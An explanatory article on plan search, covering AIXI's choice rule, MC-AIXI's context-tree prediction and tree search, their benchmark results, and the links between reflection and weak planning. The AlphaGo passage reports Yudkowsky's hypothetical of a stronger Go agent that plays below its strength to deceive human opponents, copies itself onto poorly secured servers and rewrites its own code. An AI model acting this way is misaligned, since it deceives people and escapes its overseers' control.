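# Plan search and effective action: why a planner with a predictive model can be weak, and what strengthens it

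## What it means to choose plans by their predicted results

A program that uses plan search chooses its actions by predicting what would follow from each of many candidate plans, scoring the predicted results against a goal, and starting on the plan with the best score. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s. The rule is simple, and with unlimited computation it would be enough for perfect play at chess or Go, because a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game, as Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs*, an online guide to idealised agents. Real programs that follow the rule can still be weak. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of a fully general plan searcher, has learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker, a version of Pacman and other games of about that size.

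Chess shows how long it can take to get from the rule to a working player. Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess in 1950. According to *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the AI safety reference site Arbital, Shannon gave the formula for perfect play on a computer of unlimited power almost in passing. He then turned to estimating how good a position is, so that a small search would be enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty-seven years later. *Unbounded analysis*, on the same site, argues that the impractical formula is still worth writing down, because anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with a limited amount. Someone who can solve it with infinite computing power may still be unable to solve it with a limited amount, and what else a planner needs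 in that case is disputed.

### The parts of a plan search

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines a consequentialist process as one that selects policies because of their predicted consequences. It does X because it predicts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. This is separate from the moral theory called consequentialism. One of the article's examples is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips. To infer that this machine would improve its own thinking if it could, we must assume four things: it can predict the results of improving itself and of not doing so; it predicts more paperclips if it improves itself; it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips; and it outputs the action with the better predicted outcome.

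The forecasts come from the predictive model, the part of an agent that gives the probability of each possible observation after a given sequence of actions. The ranking of outcomes comes from the goal. When forecasts are uncertain, the goal must include a numerical value for each outcome, not just a ranking, because the planner has to weigh a small chance of a very good outcome against a large chance of a moderately good one.

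A plan is a course of action over several steps, and it may depend on what the agent sees along the way. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may look inside them before opening one. The fixed sequence "look, then open the left box" wins half the time, while the conditional plan "look, then open the box with the prize" always wins. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent could meet. An agent can have a policy without doing any plan search, for instance by looking up its actions in a stored table.

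Good results are poor evidence of plan search, because a system can get them without predicting anything. Arbital calls systems pseudoconsequentialist if they behave as if they chose by future results but have no explicit model or forecast. Natural selection shapes whole organisms around reproduction in this way, and a program that has learned the video game Pong may only be repeating moves that won before. The difference shows when the environment changes. Natural selection did not immediately adjust when people began to use birth control, whereas a planner whose model included birth control would have changed its plans at once.

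Consequentialist processes also vary in breadth. A chess program may search many moves ahead, but it predicts only board positions. A person can predict that a chess move will help win a game, that winning the game will help win a tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital's article calls this cross-domain consequentialism and treats it as one of the critical aspects of human intelligence.

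### AIXI's choice rule

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is plan search without limits of breadth or depth. Its predictive model contains every computable environment, and its search runs to the end of the agent's life. The agent acts in cycles: in cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule as follows:

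$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. A program that disagrees with the agent's history so far drops out for good, and this is how AIXI learns.
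- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. One additional bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count most.
- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, $m$.
- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the agent might receive next, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because the agent will have seen the result of one action before it takes the next, as with the boxes.
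- $\arg\max$ returns the present action from which the highest expected total follows.

For example, suppose AIXI has one cycle left, can press left or right, and only three programs fit its history. The programs are 10, 11 and 12 bits long, so their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The shortest predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The other two predict 0 for left and 2 for right. Weighting the predicted rewards gives left a score of 4 × 1 = 4 and right a score of (2 + 1) × 2 = 6. AIXI therefore presses right, even though the most likely program predicts a higher reward for left.

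AIXI is the best possible agent only on average. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more, but another agent may do better than AIXI in a particular environment. Aslanides lists two results showing that an unfortunate choice of starting weights can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly, and that in some environments AIXI explores too little ever to arrive at the best behaviour.

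No computer could run the rule, because the last sum ranges over infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the required output. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some program could output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but that a version that gives up at most a small amount ε of expected reward is. The allowance helps when the estimated values of two actions approach the same number. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so a program that always outputs the action with the higher estimate might never settle.

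Restricting the hypotheses makes the rule computable but still impractical. The variant AIXI*tl* considers only hypotheses up to a length *l* that run within a time *t*. Yudkowsky (2015), in Arbital's article on AIXI, describes its demand for computing power as bounded but vast, and Hutter calls it intractable. As of 2026, Genewein and colleagues still regard practical algorithms that scale as elusive. They write that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computation for only linear gains.

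### Weak by the system's own goal

To call a planner weak, we need a measure of success that doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of its goal. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the fraction of all possible outcomes that the system would rank at least as high as the one it brought about. A smaller fraction means more optimisation. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system reaches the fourth best, the fraction is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256. Each halving of the fraction counts as one bit, so the system has achieved 8 bits of optimisation.

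A system with more hardware can hit smaller targets by brute force. Yudkowsky's next essay, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (October 2008), therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, or by the optimisation that went into building the system, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the result.

On this approach, a weak optimiser is a system that, with the computation it has, rarely achieves outcomes that rank high by its own goal across varied situations. The situations must vary because an agent in an easy environment gets good outcomes whatever it does, and a program can be very good at one game but unable to play another. A planner with a faulty predictive model may choose plans that look excellent but fail, and those failures count as weakness because the definition uses actual outcomes rather than predicted ones.

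Having a bad goal is different from being weak at planning. If a chess program aims to lose, and gets itself checkmated in nearly every game against an opponent that is also trying to lose, it is a strong optimiser with an odd goal. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser that turned a continent into paperclips would have a terrible goal but would not be weak. MC-AIXI's difficulties, by contrast, would remain even if its designers had chosen the rewards perfectly.

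The measure is less precise than it looks, because the number of bits depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, and there is no agreed list of varied situations. Comparing two planners with the same goal, the same tasks and the same amount of computation avoids most of these problems.

### What AlphaGo lacks

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat leading professional Go players in 2016 and 2017, combines tree search with learned neural networks. By the measure above, it is very strong at one game. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Yudkowsky about systems of this type in a 2022 chatroom conversation, published in January 2023. They first discussed how to recognise consequentialism. Yudkowsky's criterion is that a system keeps reaching the same kind of destination from different starting points. A blender may blend apples well without having that as a goal. He would be much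 readier to speak of a goal if, in several different houses, it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the place where the apples were and blended those. He rated AlphaGo and its relatives as more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because tree search is such a large part of them, and the text predictor GPT-2 as far less so.

Alexander then asked what AlphaGo was missing, given its tree search. Yudkowsky replied with three things that a more dangerous consequentialist about Go might do. Without being trained to, it might play below its strength against humans so that they think they have a chance and play more games, which lets it win more in total. It might also, again without training, exploit a network flaw to copy itself onto poorly defended servers and play there. Or it might rewrite parts of its own code and test whether the new code won more games.

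Alexander asked whether it was fair to put AlphaGo near the maximum of consequentialism for a system of its general capabilities. Yudkowsky answered with a drawn-out "maybe". He said that a program on an impossibly powerful computer, using just enough brute-force search to play about evenly with AlphaGo, would be more purely consequentialist over the same narrow domain. In his view, AlphaGo's weakness as a consequentialist came mostly from the weakness of what it was a consequentialist about. He added that Go is "not a reflective thing to be consequentialist about", so AlphaGo won't try to improve itself.

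The brute-force searcher and AlphaGo would win about equally often, although the first uses search alone and the second also relies on learned judgement. How purely a program chooses plans by their predicted results is therefore a separate matter from how strong it is. The three examples all require a broader predictive model, but the search method can stay the same. Luring opponents requires a model of human psychology, and escaping to a server requires a model of networks. To rewrite its own code by plan search, a program needs a model in which its actions can change that code.

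Narrowness may explain why AlphaGo never attempts some tasks, but it does not explain why MC-AIXI is weak. MC-AIXI's method is not tied to a particular game, and it starts without the rules of any. It can attempt any task but does few of them well. Yudkowsky's remark was a brief reply about one family of programs, and it should not be treated as a theory of why planners are weak.

### Three meanings of reflection

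"Reflective" can refer to at least three abilities, and a planner may have one without the others.

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to run and when to stop and act. A chess program with ten minutes on its clock, for example, has to decide which lines to search more deeply. Arbital raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable machine would have to choose its thoughts by their expected consequences. A modest form of metareasoning doesn't require predicting the consequences of each computation. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by sampling possible futures, uses a fixed formula to give more samples to actions that have looked promising.

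Self-modelling means that an agent's predictive model includes its own computation, limits or future behaviour. Hutter (2012) gave a similar definition of self-awareness in a technical sense and left open whether AIXI meets it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as an agent that does not model itself. Its formula treats the environment as separate from the agent, as a video game is separate from its player, and assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. AIXI cannot model itself because it considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIXI cannot model an environment containing a second AIXI for the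 same reason.

Yudkowsky notes that AIXI picks its next action on the assumption that its future selves will update and maximise in the same way. The inner $\max$ operators in its formula represent those later choices. A robot whose computer might overheat or lose power instead needs a model in which its own later thinking can get worse.

The remaining ability is acting to improve oneself, for example by rewriting one's code, adding memory or practising a skill. Hutter thought that AIXI would likely improve itself, since this would increase its reward. He gave that answer in one line of a list of mostly unexplored questions about a robot controlled by AIXI, and it fits badly with the video-game picture. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it would gain nothing from thinking faster, and it cannot represent its own computation as something its actions might change. Better cameras or stronger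 motors could still increase its reward.

Self-modeling and self-improvement can occur separately. A delivery robot that allows for the minutes its route planner takes is modeling itself, even if it never tries to make the planner faster. A program that makes random changes to its code and keeps those that win more games improves itself without a self-model, much as natural selection improves organisms. Reflectivity, as a general term, means using one's goal-directed reasoning to direct or improve one's own reasoning. A self-model matters here because it supplies the predictions. Without one, a planner can direct or improve its thinking only by fixed rules or by trial and error.

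### The claim and its premises

The argument that reflection is what weak planners lack has three premises.

1. With unlimited computation, plan search reaches outcomes that rank high by its goal without choosing its computations, modelling itself or acting to improve itself.
2. With the computation of real hardware, plan search needs these abilities, and without them it is a weak optimiser across varied situations.
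3. Adding them to a bounded planner closes much of the gap.

AIXI is the main support for the premise about unlimited computation, since its rule contains none of the three abilities and no agent does better on average. The premise is sound for metareasoning and for improvements to the search, because an agent with unlimited computation has no need to ration its thinking or speed it up. It is doubtful for self-modelling, because an agent whose hardware is part of the environment and can break needs a self-model however fast it computes.

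AlphaGo runs on real machines and wins at Go, though it has no model of itself and does nothing to improve itself while it plays. It would therefore refute the premise about real hardware if that premise applied to a single game with fixed rules. The premise has to be about general planners, and their weakness has other possible explanations. A general planner may have a poor predictive model. It may also lack good value estimates, which are learned guesses at how well things will go from a situation and which let the planner search less. If those are the real deficiencies, a planner could be weak and lack reflection without the lack of reflection explaining the weakness.

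Testing the last premise requires comparing planners that differ only in the reflective part and use the same total computation, including the computation used for reflection. Otherwise, the gain might come from extra computation.

Even if all three premises hold, reflection may not be a separate ingredient. Spending another second on one line of play, or replacing a slow subroutine, is an action with predictable results, just like moving a knight. A fast planner whose model includes its own computer could find such actions by ordinary plan search. Yudkowsky's remark about Go gives this view some support, because he attributes the fact that AlphaGo does not pursue self-improvement to its subject matter. But the planner has to be fast already. A slow planner has the most to gain from directing its own thinking but is the least able to work out how by searching over plans, so its designers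 or training process would have to supply some of the ability in advance.

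## Monte Carlo AIXI: the algorithm and what it achieved

MC-AIXI was the first practical agent to follow AIXI's choice rule directly. It has separate parts for prediction and planning, so we can ask how much strength it loses in each. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaced AIXI's average over all programs with an average over models that use only the recent past, computed by an algorithm called context tree weighting. It replaced AIXI's exhaustive search of possible futures with a form of Monte Carlo tree search that samples hundreds or thousands of futures before each move.

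### Predicting the next bit

MC-AIXI records its actions, observations and rewards as a string of bits. In a test task called Tiger, an action takes two bits, an observation two and a reward seven, so each cycle adds eleven bits to the history. The predictive model gives the probability that the next bit is a 1.

The simplest way to do this is to count. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which dates from 1981, counts the zeros and ones so far and adds a half to each count. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its probability for another 1 is

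$$P(1) = \frac{b + \tfrac12}{a + b + 1}$$

This gives 1/2 before any data and 5/6 after two ones and no zeros.

A single pair of counts cannot capture a pattern such as strict alternation. A prediction suffix tree therefore keeps separate counts for separate contexts, where a context is the last few bits of the history. The tree branches on the most recent bit, then on the bit before it, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the counts for that context. Branches can differ in length. One of the paper's example trees uses only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two bits if the last is 0.

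The agent doesn't know in advance which tree suits its environment, so context tree weighting averages over every tree up to a fixed depth $D$. It gives more initial weight to smaller trees, much as AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. There are two such trees for a maximum depth of 1, five for 2, 26 for 3 and more than 450,000 for 5. MC-AIXI used maximum depths from 32 to 96, which allow far too many trees to evaluate one at a time.

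Instead, the algorithm stores one full tree with counts at every node, including the internal ones, and combines them from the bottom up. For a node $n$ with children $n0$ and $n1$, it computes

$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac12\, P_{kt}^{n} + \tfrac12\, P_w^{n0}\, P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{kt}^{n}$ is the probability that the counting estimator assigns to all the bits that followed context $n$. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that branch. Nodes at the maximum depth have no children, so there $P_w^{n}$ is $P_{kt}^{n}$. Multiplying out the formula at the root gives exactly the weighted sum over all the trees. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, so the work for each bit grows linearly with the depth, although the number of trees grows doubly exponentially.

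Suppose the depth is 1 and the history is 0 1 0 1 0. The first bit is only context, which leaves 1 0 1 0 to predict. There are two trees, each with an initial weight of 1/2.

- The tree without context uses one pair of counts. It gives the four bits a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128.
- The tree with one bit of context has seen two ones after a 0 and two zeros after a 1. Each pair has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and together they give 9/64, or 18/128.

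The second tree assigns the data six times the probability that the first does, so the weights become 1/7 and 6/7. The tree without context has counted two 0s and two 1s, so it gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1. The tree with context gives 5/6, because the history ends in 0. The mixture's prediction is 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14, or about 0.79. After five bits, the predictor already favours alternation heavily, having weighted the trees using only the data.

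An agent also has to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. MC-AIXI does this by appending the action's bits to the history without updating any counts. The action can then serve as context for later bits, but the model doesn't learn to predict the agent's own choices. It next predicts the first bit of the percept (the observation and reward together), appends that bit, predicts the second, and so on. The final version of MC-AIXI has a separate context tree for each bit position in the percept (21 trees for tic-tac-toe), so statistics about a reward bit never mix with statistics about an observation bit.

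Veness and colleagues proved that the predictions converge, but they proved this only for environments whose rules don't change over time and where the next percept depends only on the latest action and a fixed number of recent cycles. The trees must also be deep enough. The total expected squared error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero.

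### Searching for an action

Exhaustive planning multiplies the work at every step by the number of actions and possible percepts, so MC-AIXI samples. Its search algorithm, ρUCT, adapts a method that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where the environment responds. These correspond to the $\max$ and sum operations in AIXI's rule. Each simulation has four phases:

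1. **Selection.** Starting from the present situation, the simulation moves down the existing tree. At a decision node it picks an action by a formula that balances promising actions against neglected ones, and at a chance node it draws a percept from the predictive model.
2. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there.
3. **Rollout.** From that node it continues with random actions, drawing percepts from the model, until it has looked a fixed number of steps ahead. This number is the search horizon.
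4. **Backup.** It then returns along the path and updates the average total reward stored at each node.

When the time or the number of simulations runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

The selection formula gives action $a$ after history $h$ the score

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

and picks the action with the highest score. $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward total of the simulations that took this action, $m$ is the number of steps left, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards per step. The division puts all values on a common scale. $T(h)$ and $T(ha)$ count the visits to the node and to the action. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the search tries an action more often. An action without any visits has an infinite score, so every action gets a trial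 before any gets a second one.

For example, suppose a node has had 100 visits. Action A has 90 of them and an average value of 0.6 on the common scale, and action B has 10 and an average of 0.5. With $C = 1$, A scores 0.83 and B scores 1.18, so the search tries B. With $C = 0.1$, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.57, so the search tries A. Raising $C$ therefore makes the search tree shallower and bushier.

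The predictive model must also change during a simulation. If the agent simulates listening at a door and hearing a tiger, its next simulated action should take that sound into account. MC-AIXI therefore updates its context trees with every simulated percept as if it were real. When the simulation ends, it undoes the updates bit by bit in reverse order. The time this takes depends on the length of the simulation, whereas rebuilding the trees from the full history would take longer as the history grew. Because the simulated agent learns during the simulation, the search can recommend an action purely for the information it provides, as long as that information leads to more reward within the horizon.

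As the number of simulations grows, the search's value estimates converge to those that AIXI's exhaustive planning would compute with the same model and horizon, and the probability of picking an inferior action goes to zero. Random rollouts do not affect this limit, because the tree eventually grows to the full horizon and replaces them. But the convergence theorem does not specify how many simulations a particular task needs. It also concerns only the model that the agent searches with, so if that model is wrong, more simulations bring the agent closer to the action that is best under the model, which may not be best in the real environment.

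Veness and colleagues combined the two limits to argue that the whole agent's average reward approaches the optimum over a long enough life, provided the environment is of the kind described above, in which no mistake is irreversible. They conceded that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because it relies on a theorem for countable sets of models and the counting estimators make their set uncountable.

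In theory, a Bayesian planner needs no special instruction to explore, because it can weigh the value of information like any other benefit. MC-AIXI's horizon was between two and twelve steps, too short to include the benefits of most information. Its designers therefore made it act at random during learning, with a slowly declining probability. In Pac-Man, that probability was still about 37% after 100,000 moves.

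### Scores on small tasks

The 2011 experiments covered nine tasks. In the main experiments, the agent first learned while exploring. The experimenters then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles.

Tiger is an example of such a task. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points and opening the right one earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two reports that agree, the average is about +6.7. A good agent therefore has to listen more than once, losing a point each time, before it opens a door. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can listen usefully only while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door.

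In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, against which the agent could earn at most 1/18 (about 0.056) per round. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random. The rock-paper-scissors opponent's only weakness was that it always played rock again after winning with rock.

The table below gives the resources MC-AIXI needed to play at a level Veness and colleagues judged optimal or nearly optimal, and the score it achieved with them. The last column shows the score when they replaced the tree search with a simpler one-step planner. This planner uses the same learned model and number of simulations, but only averages random rollouts after each possible first action.

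| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Search time per move | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze (four cells in a row, no useful observations) | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze (several places look alike) | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
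| 4×4 grid (find one corner, no useful observations) | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The times come from a workstation with eight processor cores. The tic-tac-toe score is close to the maximum average of 0.67 points per move, because a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves. But the agent needed half a million moves to reach that score against an opponent with no strategy, and five million rounds to play a three-card poker game well.

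Veness and colleagues also ran two rival general learners. U-Tree, from 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that it mixes situations of different value. Active-LZ, from 2010, builds on the Lempel–Ziv method of data compression. MC-AIXI matched or exceeded both on every task where the paper compares them. Active-LZ improved steadily but learned much more slowly, and it could not run tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it must go through every possible percept on each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its splitting tests were so slow that it completed only about 50,000 cycles in two days. No public reference version of U-Tree existed, so the experimenters had to make many design decisions, and its scores depend partly on those choices.

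The ninth task, Pac-Man, was much larger, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent moved through a 17 × 17 maze but received only 16 bits per move about nearby walls, ghosts and food. Nobody knows the optimal score. MC-AIXI scored higher with more experience, up to 250,000 moves, and with more search, up to 5,000 simulations per move. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts.

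The agent did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. It may have failed to chase ghosts because it looked only four moves ahead. The published reward scheme has no bonus for catching a ghost, so any benefit would come later, from a safer maze.

### Where the agent loses strength

The last column of the table is the best evidence on whether the model or the search mattered more. Replacing the tree search with one-step planning hardly changed the score on most tasks. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest set of tasks, where an accurate model was more important than planning several steps ahead. Extended Tiger is the exception because the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. The one-step planner lost points there on average. The experiments therefore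 provide little evidence of how well the search would do on tasks that need long plans.

The predictive model is biased toward recent bits. A context tree can use an earlier bit only after branching on the more recent ones. If ten random bits separate an important bit from the present, the tree has to learn the same fact separately for each of the 1,024 possible values of those ten bits, which a person would ignore. Each context then gets about a thousandth of the data, and a tree that large starts with a low weight.

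The depth limit also cuts off older bits. In Pac-Man each cycle takes 26 bits and the trees were 96 bits deep, so the model's predictions depended on fewer than four past cycles. This may be why the agent wandered in empty corridors, where recent observations all look the same and don't show where it came from. Veness and colleagues wrote that the agent will do poorly in environments that no tree of limited depth predicts well, and that it would need a prohibitive amount of experience in those that only a large tree predicts well. They did not expect it to cope with real images or sound.

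The search also has a problem with large sets of actions. It gives an untried action an infinite score, so at every decision node it must try each action once before it can concentrate on the good ones. This did little harm in 2011 because no task had more than nine actions. But with 1,000 possible actions and 500 simulations, the agent would have to move after trying at most half of the actions, and its search tree would never extend past the first step.

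Random rollouts make the early estimates poor. In Tiger, a random action loses about 30 points on average, because two of the three actions open a door and a random choice ignores what the agent has heard. Listening again gains only a few points, and the search has to detect that gain among rollouts whose later random actions lose tens of points. This is probably one reason the Tiger tasks needed 25,000 simulations per move when most of the others needed 2,500 or fewer. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a second context-tree predictor on the actions that the search had chosen and used its predictions in place of random moves. This significantly improved performance in the cheese maze, with similar results in the other tasks they tried.

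MC-AIXI also keeps very little of what a search has found. In the basic version, the agent clears the whole search tree after each move. The paper notes that an implementation can keep the branch that matches what happened and delete the rest. Even then, the agent has to evaluate the same kind of situation from scratch if it comes up again a thousand moves later. U-Tree and Active-LZ store value estimates and choose actions by looking them up, which takes less computation per move on small tasks. MC-AIXI's advantage is that it can make sensible local decisions with a good predictive model, even before it has learned any values.

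In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared MC-AIXI with AIQI-CTW, an agent that does no planning and uses context trees to predict its own future reward directly. On rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each, AIQI-CTW did better for the same computing time. The limited computation put MC-AIXI at a disadvantage. It had 10,000 cycles for Kuhn poker, which had taken it five million in 2011, and 40 simulations per move on the grid instead of 500. Kim and Lee acknowledged that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. They did not include Extended Tiger, the task on which tree search had made the largest difference.

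The obvious remedies for these weaknesses are better contexts, learned suggestions for actions and stored value estimates. None of them requires the agent to model itself or direct its own reasoning. The 2011 experiments did not test a version that could choose its own computations, so it is unknown how much reflection would have helped.

### Later approximations of AIXI

Later work in this line mostly improved the predictive model. Between 2012 and 2014, Veness, Marc Bellemare and others extended the averaging method to larger classes of history-based models. The 2011 paper had also proposed letting the trees branch on arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on recent bits. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). A question might concern how often the agent took some action over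 the last several steps, so one branch can summarise a long stretch of history.

With enough questions, the set of possible trees again becomes too large to handle, so the agent first selects the questions that help to predict rewards, then averages over trees that use only those. The answers to the selected questions define a fairly small set of states. The agent meets the same states repeatedly, so it can keep its search nodes and value estimates for its whole life. The better model therefore also improves the search, which needs far fewer simulations per move.

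Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested Φ-AIXI-CTW on controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, based on real email contacts. The agent saw only test results, many of them missing, and could vaccinate or quarantine groups of people or do nothing. It chose its questions from a list of 1,489. Two rival methods that build decision trees from the same list failed to improve, while Φ-AIXI-CTW learned plausible strategies. It quarantined almost all the time when vaccines were weak and mostly vaccinated when they were strong.

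The agent's designers judged that it had not found the best strategy, except perhaps in the experiment with weak vaccines. It never learned that vaccinating the same person more than twice is useless, because the questions on its list did not provide enough information. Its performance depended heavily on how it selected questions, and with a standard selection method its average reward fell during training. The agent is more capable than MC-AIXI on structured problems, partly because people who knew what was worth asking about an epidemic supplied its questions.

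An agent whose set of models is fixed in advance may also be wrong in ways that no amount of data can correct. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addresses this with DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that accepts new models from a human operator while it runs. A new model has no record of predictions, so the agent treats it as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture up to that point. A good model added late can then gain influence quickly, and a bad one loses it. When memory runs short, a new model can replace an old one.

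DynamicHedgeAIXI weights its models by how well they predict rewards. Each model comes with its own policy and estimates the value of each action under that policy, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted average value. In tests that again included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to new models that improved its performance. Yang-Zhao and colleagues called it the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. However, a person or a separate training process has to supply the new models.

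## Why faster hardware alone does not rescue plan search

Running the same planner on a faster computer helps much less than one might expect, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. MC-AIXI's Pac-Man scores did rise when it ran more simulations per move, which a faster computer would allow in the same amount of time.

With $b$ actions available at each step and a horizon of $h$ steps, there are $b^h$ action sequences. Four actions and 20 steps give $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that predicts the results of a million sequences per second would need almost 13 days to go through them and choose one action. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish in 18 minutes, but in 13 days it could look only 25 steps ahead instead of 20. In general, a speed-up by a factor of $s$ adds $\log s / \log b$ steps to the horizon, so with four actions, doubling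 the speed adds half a step.

### Slow predictions and chance events

A million sequences per second is a high estimate for a planner that learns its own model. In the Tiger task, MC-AIXI simulated about 2,400 futures per second, and at that rate the 1.1 trillion sequences would take over 14 years. Detailed models are usually even slower. If a model takes a thousand times as long per prediction, the planner loses the same five steps that a thousandfold faster computer would add.

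Chance makes the tree wider. If each action can lead to either of two observations, a 20-step search has to cover $(4 \times 2)^{20}$ possible histories, about a million times as many as before. At a million per second, this takes about 36,500 years. Listing every conditional plan separately would take even longer. Even over three steps there are 16,384 plans, because each must specify one of four actions at each of seven decision points. Working backward through the tree and choosing the best action at each point finds the best of these plans by examining only 512 histories.

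Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed to account for chance. A program can estimate the average reward of one fixed plan by simulating it 10,000 times. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the typical error is at most 0.005, however many outcomes are possible. Sampling helps less with the number of plans to search. Suppose a combination lock needs 20 turns with four options each, and the agent gets a reward only when the lock opens. A random sequence has one chance in 1.1 trillion of opening it, and a failed attempt doesn't reveal which turns were right. Searches like MC-AIXI's, which concentrate on promising actions, help when good plans look better than bad ones early on.

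Merging situations that recur can help far more. Suppose an agent on a 4×4 grid can see which cell it is in and knows the result of every move. It can work backward from the last step, storing the best reward it can get from each cell with one step left, then with two, and so on. For 20 steps, this takes 16 × 4 × 20 = 1,280 predictions instead of 1.1 trillion. AIXI's rule cannot use this shortcut because it conditions on the whole history, and no history occurs twice.

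The shortcut also depends on the agent facing a manageable number of situations and being able to tell them apart. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) collects the relevant results. If the agent sees the complete state of its environment, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but even Pac-Man has about 10⁶⁰ states. If part of the state is hidden, deciding whether any policy scores above a given level is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

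### AIXI*tl*

Real planners also have to learn their predictive models. One way to make AIXI computable is to average only over environment programs of at most $l$ bits that answer within $t$ steps. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts the cost of choosing one action this way at the order of

$$b^h \cdot o^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

where $o$ is the number of possible percepts. The factor $2^l$ counts the programs, and the first two factors are the search tree from before. The guarantee for this agent is also weak, since it compares the agent only with other brute-force planners. Hutter notes that a chess program which searches by brute force for a reasonable time plays very poorly.

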